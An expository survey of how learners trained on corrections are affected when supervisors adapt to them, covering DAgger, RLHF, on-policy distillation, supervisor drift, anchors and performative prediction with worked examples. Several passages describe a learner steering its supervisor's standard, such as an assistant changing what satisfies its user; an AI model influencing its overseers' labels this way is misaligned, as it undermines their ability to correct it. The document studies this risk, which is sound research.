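# What learners absorb when supervisors adapt their corrections to the learner's current behavior

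## How a supervisor can adapt to a learner, and what could be learned

Many machine learning systems learn from corrections. A supervisor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, watches the system in training, called the learner, and supplies the right action, a score, praise or criticism. The learner's current way of acting is its policy. Supervisors often adapt their corrections to that policy by helping where the learner is failing now and praising what is good for its current level. The intended target is the behavior the supervisor wanted before training began, which the learner may or may not end up with.

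Suppose a trainer wants a delivery robot to take the shortest path around a flower bed. At first the robot drives straight through the flowers. When it then tries a long detour, the trainer praises it for sparing them. Once the robot has learned the short path, the trainer scolds it for taking the same detour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call this strategy policy shaping. They recommend it because it gives the learner a direction to move in at every stage, even when the best behavior is still far beyond what it can do.

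The trainer in this story never changed her mind about the target, but she might have. After watching the detour fifty times, she could have come to think it was fine and stopped scolding. Training would then have settled on a route she did not want at the start. In that case, the robot could have acquired the standard she began with, the one she ended with, or something else.

### Four ways of learning from a supervisor

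In imitation learning, the learner copies an expert. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, records which action the expert took in each state (the situation at one moment) and fits a policy to those pairs. Because experts make few mistakes, the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If a learner driving a car drifts toward the edge of the road, it reaches states that no expert drove into, errs again, and drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At one error per thousand decisions and 50 steps, that is up to 2.5 mistakes, compared with 0.05 if errors did not compound.

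Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner acts on its own, and the program saves every state it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new labels join all the old ones.
5. The learner retrains on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

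In step 3, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes it, the expert decides whether it agrees with what the learner did and, if not, what the learner should have done. Researchers call states that the learner's own policy produced "on-policy". In early rounds the expert can also make some of the decisions, because an inexperienced learner reaches states that a better one will never see. The expert's share then shrinks toward zero. At the end, the procedure returns whichever round's policy did best on a validation test. The expert's rule for choosing actions stays the same throughout, and Ross and colleagues prove their guarantee for such a fixed expert.

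Demonstrations are sometimes impossible to give. It is often easier to look at two attempts and pick the better one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. Finally they let the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores. In the usual model of preference, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, set out, the probability that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 is

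exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two. A lead of one point means a predicted preference of about 73%.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks where a program can check the answer. The learner's behavior cannot change this source of correction, nor can it change a reward model that developers keep frozen. But if developers keep gathering comparisons on the learner's newest outputs and retrain the reward model on them, the reward model can shift along with the learner.

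Distillation trains one model, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. At each point in a text, a teacher language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the student learns to match all of these probabilities instead of a single right answer. In the older form, the student trains on text that somebody else wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities at each point in it, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. When the student takes a wrong step in a math solution, the teacher predicts how to continue from that wrong step, which no prewritten solution would contain. Song and Zheng trace the motivation back to DAgger. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026)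 cautions that "on-policy" specifies only whose text the training uses, and that the feedback on that text can take many forms.

In a curriculum, the supervisor starts the learner on easy tasks and moves to harder ones, either on a fixed schedule or when the learner seems ready. Animal trainers use a related method called shaping. In B. F. Skinner's version, a pigeon first gets food for turning slightly toward a spot, then only for moving closer to it, and finally only for touching it with its beak.

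### What a supervisor can adapt

In the mildest adaptation, the supervisor changes only which situations it corrects. One task Ross and colleagues used was steering a kart in a racing game. If the kart keeps running wide on a bend, DAgger collects many states from the edge of the track, and the expert labels them. Each label is still exactly what the expert would do in that state.

A supervisor can go further and change which action it recommends. He, Eisner and Daume (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, replace DAgger's expert with a coach, for cases where the expert's action is too hard for the learner to copy. In each state the coach shows the action with the highest value of

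λ × (the learner's score for the action) − (the action's task loss).

The score measures how strongly the learner leans toward the action, and the loss measures how bad the action is for the task. Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, while a decent one has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. With λ at 1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the coach shows the decent action. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.02 and −0.08, so the coach shows the best one. He et al. lower λ as training goes on, so that the coach grows "harsher" and approaches the expert. If λ stayed high, the labels could remain somewhere between what the expert would do and what the learner was already inclined to do.

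Then there is the strength of praise and blame relative to present performance, which is what happened to the delivery robot. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the value of following the current policy from s. Suppose the route through the flowers has a value of 0, the detour 6 and the short path 10. While the robot nearly always drives through the flowers, V is close to 0 and the detour gets feedback of about +6. Once the robot nearly always takes the short path, V is close to 10 and the detour gets about −4. The detour's feedback falls because V has risen, even though the ranking of the routes is the same. Feedback of this kind is policy-dependent, because it reflects how the learner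 usually behaves as well as the action itself.

What the learner absorbs then depends largely on how its algorithm interprets the feedback. Zhang and colleagues contrast methods that treat feedback as policy-dependent with an older method, TAMER, which treats each rating as an evaluation of the action alone. An algorithm like TAMER would treat the early +6 as a lasting measure of the detour's value.

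Last, the standard can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to keep good habits. Alice ends up happy with unhealthy eating, so the assistant is doing what "final Alice" wants, although "initial Alice" would have found it horrifying.

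With only the record of corrections, it is hard to tell these adaptations apart. The log would show "detour: good" whether the trainer was offering an easier step on the way, was praising progress, or had stopped caring about the short path.

### What the learner could end up with

Suppose a publisher wants summaries of 100 words, and the learner starts out writing 200. Raters judge the learner's summaries, and the learner trains on their judgments. The publisher could see any of four results.

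| Result | Standard before training | Raters' standard at the end | What the learner writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | 100 words | 100 words | 100 words |
| Supervisor's final standard | 100 words | 150 words | 150 words |
| Co-adapted compromise | 100 words | 150 words | 150 words |
| Residue of earlier corrections | 100 words | 100 words | 120 words |

The second and third rows have the same numbers but different causes. The publisher may have adopted a new house style halfway through, which the raters followed and the learner then picked up from them. In that case, the result is the supervisor's final standard. Alternatively, the raters may have grown used to long summaries because the learner kept producing them, while the learner shortened its summaries to please the raters, and the two met at 150. That result is a co-adapted compromise, which both sides accept but which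 differs from the intended target because each moved toward the other.

In the last row, the raters want 100 words, either again or still, but they once praised 150 as an improvement on 200, and that praise still has some influence on the learner. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in robots. A person who sees a robot turn too little may only signal "more". Many methods convert that signal into a label a small step beyond the robot's current action. If the robot turns 10 degrees and the step is 2, the stored label is 12, though the right turn may be 30. Once the robot has learned to turn 28 degrees, the old label pulls it back toward 12. Some systems therefore keep only recent feedback. DAgger retrains on old labels as well as new ones without this problem, because a fixed expert would give the same labels again.

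To find out which result occurred, a researcher needs to test the learner against a standard fixed before training. The publisher can write down the 100-word rule, or have raters grade a set of summaries on the first day and keep those grades unchanged, then score the trained learner against the rule or the grades. Asking the raters at the end whether they are satisfied is not enough, because training makes the learner and supervisor agree in any case, and the raters would say yes in all of the first three rows. The test should also cover situations that the learner reaches by itself, or it will miss the errors that compound.

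The fixed test distinguishes the first row from the rest. Also measuring the raters' final standard identifies residue, because in that case the learner fails by both measures. A researcher can distinguish the two middle rows by pairing similar raters with a learner that starts at 60 words. If the raters again settle at 150 words, something outside the loop changed their standard. If they settle at 80, they were probably following the learner.

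A learner that fails the fixed test may still have improved, because the original standard may have been poor. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot kept to that standard, it would keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would later have come to question them. The test measures how far the learner has departed from the original standard, and somebody still has to judge whether the departure was an improvement.

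### Kinds of evidence

Proofs can establish where a learner ends up for any supervisor that meets their assumptions, but real people may not meet them. Experiments with a programmed teacher, on robots or language models, come closest to a clean test because researchers can write the intended target into the code and score the learner against it at any time. But such a teacher adapts only in the ways its programmer chose, so these experiments can miss changes that occur in people, such as getting bored or coming to like the behavior they set out to correct.

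That requires human supervisors. Their targets are harder to determine, so a careful experimenter assigns one, as MacGlashan and colleagues did when they told participants which route a virtual dog should learn. Studies of raters can test the narrower question of whether a person who has seen many outputs still grades by the same criteria. Such a study can show that a rater's standard changed without showing that any learner absorbed the change. Curriculum and shaping studies can hold the final task fixed and vary only the training that leads to it, which makes them a good place to look for lasting effects of how the learner was trained.

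Reports from deployed language models have a realism that laboratory work lacks, but they are the hardest to interpret because developers may change several things between versions, and outsiders may have no record of what the supervisors originally wanted. Interpreting any kind of study also requires knowing whether the loop had an anchor, such as a program that checked the learner's answers. If a learner reached its target with such a check in place, the result is weak evidence of where it would have gone with only the adapting supervisor to guide it.

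## Theory: what a learner converges to when its teacher changes

DAgger is the easiest case to analyze because its expert never changes. If the expert can change, anyone proving something about the learner has to choose whether to judge it by the labels of the first expert, the last expert, or each expert along the way.

### A fixed expert

Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game. In each round, the learner commits to a policy, acts, and then incurs a loss that measures how far its actions were from the expert's on the states it reached. The next round may bring different states, so a policy that did well in one round can do badly in the next.

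Researchers score a player of such a game by its regret. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that define a policy, θᵢ for the ones the learner used in round i, and lᵢ(θ) for the loss that θ would incur on the states of round i. Static regret is

Σᵢ lᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of Σᵢ lᵢ(θ),

which is the learner's total loss minus the total for the best single policy it could have used throughout. Dynamic regret lets the comparison policy change every round:

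Σᵢ [lᵢ(θᵢ) − min over θ of lᵢ(θ)].

Suppose the right answer is 0 in odd rounds and 10 in even rounds, and a learner always answers 5. Its squared loss is 25 each round. No other constant answer does better over an even number of rounds, so the learner's static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret grows by 25 a round, because a player who knew each round's answer would have lost nothing. An algorithm has "no regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round approaches zero.

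DAgger's guarantee needs only a bound on static regret. Because the algorithm is no-regret, its average loss over all rounds is at most ε plus a remainder that vanishes as the number of rounds grows, where ε is the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one round's policy does no worse than the average, so some policy in the sequence has a loss close to ε on the states it reaches by itself. Ross and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, which curves upward by at least some fixed amount everywhere. The remainder then shrinks to the order of 1/T after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, the number of steps in the task.

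They also convert this into a bound on how well the learner does the task:

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + u × T × ε + a constant.

Here u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterward. When u is 1, mistakes add up but don't compound. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for plain imitation.

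The guarantee is also weak when ε, the error of the best policy in hindsight, is large. This happens when the learner can only represent simple steering rules and the expert's rule is complicated. The learner can then miss the intended target even if the expert never changes. A more flexible learner would remove this shortfall, but not the failures caused by a changing supervisor.

### A supervisor that settles down

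Supervisors often improve while they teach. A person may be new to the controls of a robot, or a planning program may still be estimating how the robot moves. Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2019), in *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor*, replace the single expert with a sequence of supervisors ψ₁, ψ₂, and so on up to ψₙ. Supervisor ψᵢ gives the labels in round i. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's actions and the labels, averaged over those states:

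lᵢ(θ, ψ) = average over the states of round i of ‖learner's action − ψ's label‖².

The learner trains on lᵢ(θ, ψᵢ), because ψᵢ is the only supervisor available in round i. Balakrishna and colleagues nevertheless judge it by lᵢ(θ, ψₙ), using the labels that the last supervisor would have given in every round. Their theorem relates the two:

regret against ψₙ ≤ ordinary regret + 4δ × Σᵢ dᵢ.

"Ordinary regret" is computed from the labels the learner actually received. δ is the largest distance between two possible actions, and dᵢ is the average distance between ψᵢ's labels and ψₙ's on the states of round i.

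The proof takes three steps:

1. Take the learner's loss in round i under the last supervisor's labels and swap in the labels it really received. If a is the learner's action, b the last supervisor's label and c the label received, then ‖a − b‖² − ‖a − c‖² is at most 2‖a − b‖ × ‖b − c‖. No two actions are more than δ apart, so the swap changes the loss by at most 2δdᵢ.
2. Do the same for the policy that is best by the last supervisor's labels. This costs another 2δdᵢ.
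3. Both policies now face the labels that the learner received. By those labels, the comparison policy cannot beat the best policy in hindsight, so what is left is at most the ordinary regret.

The extra term tends to zero if the labels settle, meaning that the distance between round i's labels and all later ones shrinks to zero in every state as i grows. This is because the average of a sequence that tends to zero also tends to zero. The average regret against the last supervisor therefore tends to zero whenever the ordinary average regret does.

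This can take many rounds. Suppose the task has only one state, actions run from 0 to 1, and the label in round i is 1 − 1/i, so that it climbs through 0, 0.5 and 0.67 toward 1. After ten rounds the extra term is 0.77 per round. The worst possible loss is 1, so the bound guarantees very little. After a thousand rounds the term is down to 0.026. A learner that, like DAgger, fits all the labels it has received would choose their mean. The early labels hold that mean down to 0.71 after ten rounds, when the newest label is already 0.9, but later labels raise it to 0.993 after a thousand.

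The static result requires strongly convex losses, a bounded range of actions, and labels that settle. Neural networks generally do not have convex losses, and early wrong labels can continue to affect them after the teacher stops giving those labels.

For dynamic regret, Balakrishna and colleagues also assume that a small change in the policy leads to only a small change in the states the learner visits, and that the loss curves strongly enough to outweigh that change. Otherwise each update could send the learner into states where a quite different policy is best, and it would always be adjusting to the previous round. Under these assumptions, suitable algorithms do nearly as well on average as the best policy for each round, when both are judged by the last supervisor's labels. Balakrishna and colleagues find this surprising because the last supervisor had not yet given any labels. It is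 less surprising given that most rounds in a long run come late, when the labels have almost stopped changing.

The theorem always compares the learner with the last supervisor. ψ₁ enters the result only as one more source of error, so the theorem cannot show that the learner acquired what the first supervisor wanted. It also does not establish that the last supervisor is any good. Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees require only convergence, and that they separately assume the labels improve as measured by the task's reward. That assumption was reasonable for their robot tests, in which the supervisor was a planner that learned from data, but it is much less obvious for a person who slowly gets used to what the learner does.

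The proof also doesn't restrict why the supervisor changes. ψᵢ may depend on everything the learner has done so far, and in the robot tests it did, because the planner learned from the learner's own movements. The proof therefore covers a supervisor that drifts toward the learner, as long as it eventually stops drifting.

### When the supervisor also moves toward the learner

Suppose the learner's behavior and the supervisor's standard are each a single number. The learner starts at 0 and the supervisor at 10, the intended target. In every round, the learner moves 30% of the gap toward the supervisor, while the supervisor, getting used to the learner's behavior, moves 10% of the gap toward the learner.

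The first gap is 10, so the learner moves up to 3 and the supervisor down to 9. The gap is now 6, and the next round takes them to 4.8 and 8.4. Each round shrinks the gap to 0.6 times its previous size, and they converge to 7.5.

It is possible to predict the meeting point without running the rounds. If the gap is g, the learner rises by 0.3g and the supervisor falls by 0.1g. The quantity

0.1 × learner + 0.3 × supervisor

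therefore changes by 0.03g − 0.03g, which is zero. It starts at 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 and stays there. When the two meet at some value x, 0.4x must equal 3, so x is 7.5.

The learner covers three quarters of the distance because it moves three times as fast as the supervisor. If the supervisor moved by only 0.01 of the gap, they would meet at about 9.7, and at equal speeds they would meet at 5. The meeting point also depends on where the learner starts. If it started at 20, with the original speeds, they would meet at 12.5. The publisher's raters and learner met halfway, so they would have been moving at equal speeds.

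All the assumptions of the static theorem hold here. The loss is a squared distance, actions lie between 0 and 10, and the supervisor's labels settle quickly. The theorem's conclusion also holds, since the learner converges to the supervisor's final label of 7.5. Its total regret against that label never exceeds 88, however long training goes on, so after a thousand rounds it averages less than 0.1 per round. But the final label is 2.5 below the intended target of 10. The learner's total loss against that target is about 6,430 after a thousand rounds and grows by another 6.25 every round.

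With an anchor, the supervisor also moves 0.05 of the way back toward 10 in each round, perhaps because it rereads the original instructions. The only resting point is then 10, because the learner stays still only when it agrees with the supervisor, and once they agree, the supervisor stays still only at 10.

| Round | Learner, no anchor | Supervisor, no anchor | Learner, anchor | Supervisor, anchor |
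|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 8.40 | 4.80 | 8.45 |
| 5 | 6.92 | 7.69 | 7.01 | 7.98 |
| 10 | 7.45 | 7.52 | 7.88 | 8.18 |
| 20 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 8.56 | 8.73 |
| 50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| 100 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 9.92 | 9.93 |

For the first few rounds the anchor makes hardly any difference, and the supervisor still drifts to just below 8 before it turns around. By round 10 the learner and supervisor are only 0.3 apart, and a developer who stopped when the two nearly agreed would leave the learner at 7.88. After the early rounds, the learner's remaining distance from the target shrinks by less than 4% per round, so the learner doesn't come within 0.1 of the target until round 93.

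A stronger pull toward the anchor would speed this up without changing where it ends, so in this example even a weak anchor is enough, given time. An anchor at the wrong value would bring the learner and supervisor to that value just as effectively. Both results depend on nothing else in the loop pulling toward a fixed value. Suppose a penalty for departing from its original behavior also pulls the learner 0.05 of the way back toward 0 in each round. The learner then settles at 6.67 and the supervisor at 7.78, and further training does not bring them to 10.

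### Stable points and optimal points

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied the same kind of loop under the name performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. They have mostly looked at people's behavior instead of a teacher's labels. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route home from a concert. So many drivers follow the prediction that the route fills up and is no longer the fastest.

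In the theory, the distribution map D is a function that gives the data that will appear once a model θ is in use. D(θ) can include the situations that come up, the right answers to them, or both. DAgger with a fixed expert fits this description because the states depend on the policy, although the answers to them don't change. If the supervisor drifts, the answers change as well.

There are two notions of a good outcome:

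- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that it induces. Someone who retrained on those data would get the same model back.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of all when each model faces the data that it would itself induce.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, compare a stable point to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They compare an optimal point to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and takes the other's response into account.

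*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a small lending example to show how the stable and optimal points can differ. Applicants are of two equally common types, A and B. A lender's model predicts that type A repays with probability 0.5 + θ and type B with probability 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, so the more the model separates the types, the further apart their true repayment probabilities move. In the paper, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal point is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

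For example, if μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable value of θ is 0.125. At that value, the lender correctly predicts that 62.5% of type A applicants will repay. At the optimal value, about 0.167, it predicts 66.7% but only 63.3% repay. Despite this error, its average squared loss is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because pushing the two types' repayment rates further apart makes each applicant's outcome easier to predict. If the lender retrained from the optimal value, θ would move back toward 0.125.

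Ordinary retraining thus leads to stable points at best, because it takes the latest data as given. To look for an optimal point, a developer has to learn how the data change with the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyzes one method, in which the developer deploys two slightly different models, compares the losses that follow, and moves toward the better one. Optimality is also harder to verify because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it requires knowing what would have happened under every other model, while stability can be checked with only one model and its own data.

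Neither notion implies the other, and a stable point can be very bad. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites worst cases from earlier work in which the stable solution has the highest loss of any solution when each is evaluated on the data it induces.

Stability and optimality have a further problem when the learner has a supervisor, because both measure loss against the labels the supervisor ends up giving, and those may have moved. In the drift example without an anchor, if the learner stayed at 0, the supervisor would move closer every round until it also reached 0. The learner would then have zero loss on the labels it induced, so 0, like every other number, would be both stable and optimal even though the learner had learned nothing.

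If the learner stayed at L, a supervisor with the anchor would settle on a label two thirds of the way from 10 to L. The learner would match that label only at L = 10, so the stable point, the optimal point and the intended target coincide. They also coincide when the expert is fixed and the learner can copy it perfectly, since a perfect copy has no loss on any states. In general, though, a proof that training reaches a stable or optimal point does not show how close the learner is to the target unless the labels are also known to have stayed close to it.

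Aiming for optimality seems the riskier of the two when the supervisor is a person. A learner trained only to match the latest labels may change how its supervisor labels as a side effect, but one that accounts for the supervisor's response can lower its loss by steering those labels, much as Alice's assistant raised her future satisfaction by changing what satisfied her.

### When stable points exist and how to find them

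The basic result, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that introduced performative prediction, concerns a single number:

ρ = (how far the data move per unit of change in the model) × (how much the loss gradient responds to the data) ÷ (how strongly the loss curves).

Roughly, ρ is an upper limit on how far the retrained model moves when the deployed one moves by one unit. If ρ is below 1, there is a unique stable point, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. In the lending example, each retraining cuts the distance to a fifth, so starting from θ = 0 the model moves to 0.1, 0.12 and 0.124, approaching 0.125. The condition ρ < 1 resembles the one for dynamic regret with a converging supervisor, which also required the loss to curve strongly enough to outweigh the learner's effect on its own data.

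The unanchored supervisor, who eventually accepts whatever the learner does, has ρ = 1, and in that case the stable points form a line. When ρ is above 1, retraining can diverge even if the only stable point is the correct one. For example, a teacher who wants 10 might overcorrect by always giving a label on the other side of 10 from the learner and 1.5 times as far away. A learner that starts at 9 and adopts each label moves to 11.5, then 7.75, then about 13.4.

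Anagnostides and colleagues showed in January 2026 that even methods cleverer than retraining are unlikely to cope with strong feedback in general. Finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method, and finding a Nash equilibrium is the best-known example. The result holds even in the simple setting where the loss is squared and the data shift linearly with the model. They also proved that any method that relies on retraining and observing the result needs, in the worst case, a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Above ρ = 1, efficient methods exist only in a very thin band, which narrows as the required precision increases.

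Sometimes no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo recall an example in which the correct answer is 1 whenever the model's prediction is at most 1/2, and 0 whenever it is higher. No prediction matches the answer it causes, and retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur in practice wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, schools may offer extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

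Their solution is to run any no-regret algorithm, keep the models from all T rounds rather than a single one, and pick one at random for each new case. This mixture is stable up to an error of at most the total regret divided by T, meaning that no single model would have done better on average by more than that on the data the mixture induces. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model. The difference in their expected losses splits into the regret, which is small by assumption, and a sum of sampling errors, which average out because each round's data are a fresh draw given the model in use. The proof doesn't require knowing how the data respond to the model. The error falls like 1/√T for convex losses and like (log T)/T for strongly convex ones.

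The result extends to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, a setting that better describes a rater with a memory. Farina and Perdomo show that the sequence of models there is stable in the sense that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss over the same data. The drift example meets this condition because the learner's total loss against the labels it was given never exceeds 157. Its average loss therefore goes to zero, while the pair settles at 7.5.

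If no-regret learning produces a stable outcome however the supervisor responds, we need not worry that the feedback loop will never settle. But stability is then weak evidence about the target, because the outcome is stable whether the supervisor kept their standard or gave it up.

A practical drawback of the mixture is that it takes many rounds, each of which requires deploying a model and waiting for the response. A follow-up paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is the acceptable error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 46 deployments, compared with 10,000 for the earlier method with convex losses. The paper also proves that no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. When ρ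 is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in its mixture gives a single stable model. A number of deployments proportional to d is impractical for a neural network with billions of parameters, and the network's loss is not convex anyway.

Lee and Zrnic come closest to a general theory of anchors. In their setting, a share w of the data comes from a source that the model cannot influence, and the rest responds to the model as before. This lowers the factor that governs retraining from ρ to (1 − w)ρ. If half the labels in the exaggerating teacher example were replaced with a fixed label of 10, the factor would drop from 1.5 to 0.75, and the learner would go from 9 to 10.75, 9.44 and 10.42, closing in on 10. The anchored supervisor in the drift example works the same way, with the original instructions supplying one third of its eventual label.

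An outside source has this effect only if it stays fixed. Lee and Zrnic simulated a lender using records of 30,000 credit card customers, where some applicants adjusted their features to get a favorable prediction and others did not. When the applicants who did not adjust stayed the same throughout, regret fell as their share grew, and it was lowest when nobody responded to the model. When that group instead changed at random from round to round, the retrained model did better the faster the group's share shrank. A fixed answer sheet would be like the unchanging group, and a panel of outside raters whose membership and instructions kept changing would be closer to the randomly changing one, even if none of the raters had ever seen the learner's work.

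## Robot experiments with programmed teachers

A programmed teacher allows a clean test because researchers can score the learner by the task reward, whether or not the learner agrees with the teacher. They write the reward into the simulator, for example as a penalty on the distance between a gripper and its goal, and add up the reward while the learner acts alone.

In most of these experiments, the teacher also chooses its actions using the same reward that measures success. This keeps the teacher's goal fixed, so the results apply most directly to supervisors who adapt their teaching while something outside their interaction with the learner still defines success.

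### A planner that improves while it teaches

Balakrishna and colleagues tested their theory of converging supervisors with PETS, a planning program that learns a model of how a robot moves. PETS chooses actions by simulating many action sequences in this model and searching for one with a high reward. Early in training the model is poor, so its plans are poor too. Training followed DAgger's usual rounds with PETS as the expert, but after each episode PETS also added the learner's recorded movements to its data and refitted its model.

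PETS was trained only on the learner's movements, so the learner affected how well PETS modeled the robot, but not which reward it planned for. If the learner never touched an object, PETS might not have learned how the object slides. Balakrishna and colleagues suggest adding noise to the learner's actions to prevent this, though they did not need to on their tasks.

The experiments compared three controllers: the learner, its teacher (a PETS planner trained only on the learner's data), and a copy of PETS trained on data it collected itself. A gap between the first two would mean that the learner was failing to absorb its teacher's current behavior, and a gap between the two planners would mean that training on the learner's data had produced a worse teacher.

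In simulated reaching and pushing with a robot arm, the learner closely matched both planners, although it needed slightly more data than the independent PETS. This was true of both a linear learner, which satisfies the theorems' convexity assumption, and a small neural network, which does not. The task on a da Vinci surgical robot was to move the tips of one or two arms to given positions. The network again matched its teacher closely, but took longer to do so with two arms.

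The paper gives more prominence to speed. The learner produced its actions 20 to 80 times faster than PETS. In simulated reaching, an episode took 0.29 seconds with the learner and about 25 seconds with PETS. On the surgical robot, whole episodes ran only about 1.5 times faster because the hardware limited the rate of commands. Speed is a good reason to train such a learner, but it is not evidence of what the learner absorbed.

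The tracking result suggests that the oldest labels in DAgger's collection, which came from a planner that still had a poor model of the robot, did not do much lasting harm to the learner's performance. If they had, the learner should have stayed well below its final teacher, and it did not, at least in the three runs that Balakrishna and colleagues made of each experiment. Reward would not reveal a lasting effect that doesn't lower it, such as a habit of approaching the goal from an odd angle. To find that, a researcher could train a second learner only on the finished planner's labels and compare the two learners' movements.

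### Teachers that see more than the learner

Robot engineers often train a teacher in a simulator, where it can use the exact position of every object, and then train a learner that works from camera images to copy it. The teacher learns quickly because it doesn't have to interpret pictures. But *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reported that learners that copied a stronger expert with DAgger improved fast at first, then leveled off below learners that trained on the task reward.

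Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, use a frozen lake to explain why. (A POMDP is a task in which the agent sees only part of the situation.) The agent must get to the other side, and a patch of ice somewhere in the middle is weak. The agent loses 2 points for each step and 100 for falling through the ice, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. The teacher knows where the patch is, so it crosses the ice safely and averages 10.66. A learner that copies the teacher also sets off across the ice, but the image it sees does not show the patch, and it averages −26.6. It could have scored 4 by walking around the lake, but the teacher never demonstrates that route because it doesn't need it.

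In a second task, the agent can press a button to find out where the goal is. The teacher already knows where the goal is and never presses the button. The learner copies this too and averages −54, although pressing the button would have earned it 2.

More labels don't solve the problem. Warrington and colleagues prove that the closest possible copy of such a teacher follows the rule

learner's probability of an action, given what it sees = the teacher's average probability of that action over all the situations that look like this.

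If the teacher turns left in half of the situations that look the same to the learner and right in the other half, the learner picks left or right at random. *PAST* (2026) includes an extreme case for language models, in which a teacher with hidden information always succeeds but training on its corrections does not change the learner at all.

The loss is easiest to calculate in an example from *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025). A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and it is worth 2 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The teacher knows where it is and earns 1.5 on average. A learner that copies the teacher without knowing where the prize is opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average. It would average 1 by always opening the left door, but it can't discover this from the labels, which record only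 where the prize was, not what it was worth.

### Moving the teacher toward the learner

Warrington and colleagues respond by changing the teacher. Their method, adaptive asymmetric DAgger, repeats three steps:

1. The program collects experience, mostly or entirely with the learner in control.
2. It adjusts the teacher to raise the reward that a learner copying it would earn.
3. The learner copies the adjusted teacher.

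Ordinary training would use step 2 to raise the teacher's own reward. In the lake example, the teacher earns more by crossing the ice than by walking around, but a learner that copies it falls through. The adjusted teacher therefore walks around, even though it has the information to cross safely.

Warrington and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best policy available to a learner with that limited view. The proof requires exact updates and that both policies be flexible enough to represent the solution. The working algorithm only approximates the updates, but over 20 random seeds it reliably found the best policy on the lake and the button task, while the other methods failed on at least one of them.

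The researchers also tracked the disagreement between teacher and learner. With a fixed teacher, it leveled off at a high value. With the adaptive teacher, it rose at first, while the teacher was still using its extra information, and then fell toward zero. The high reward shows that the behavior the teacher and learner agreed on was useful.

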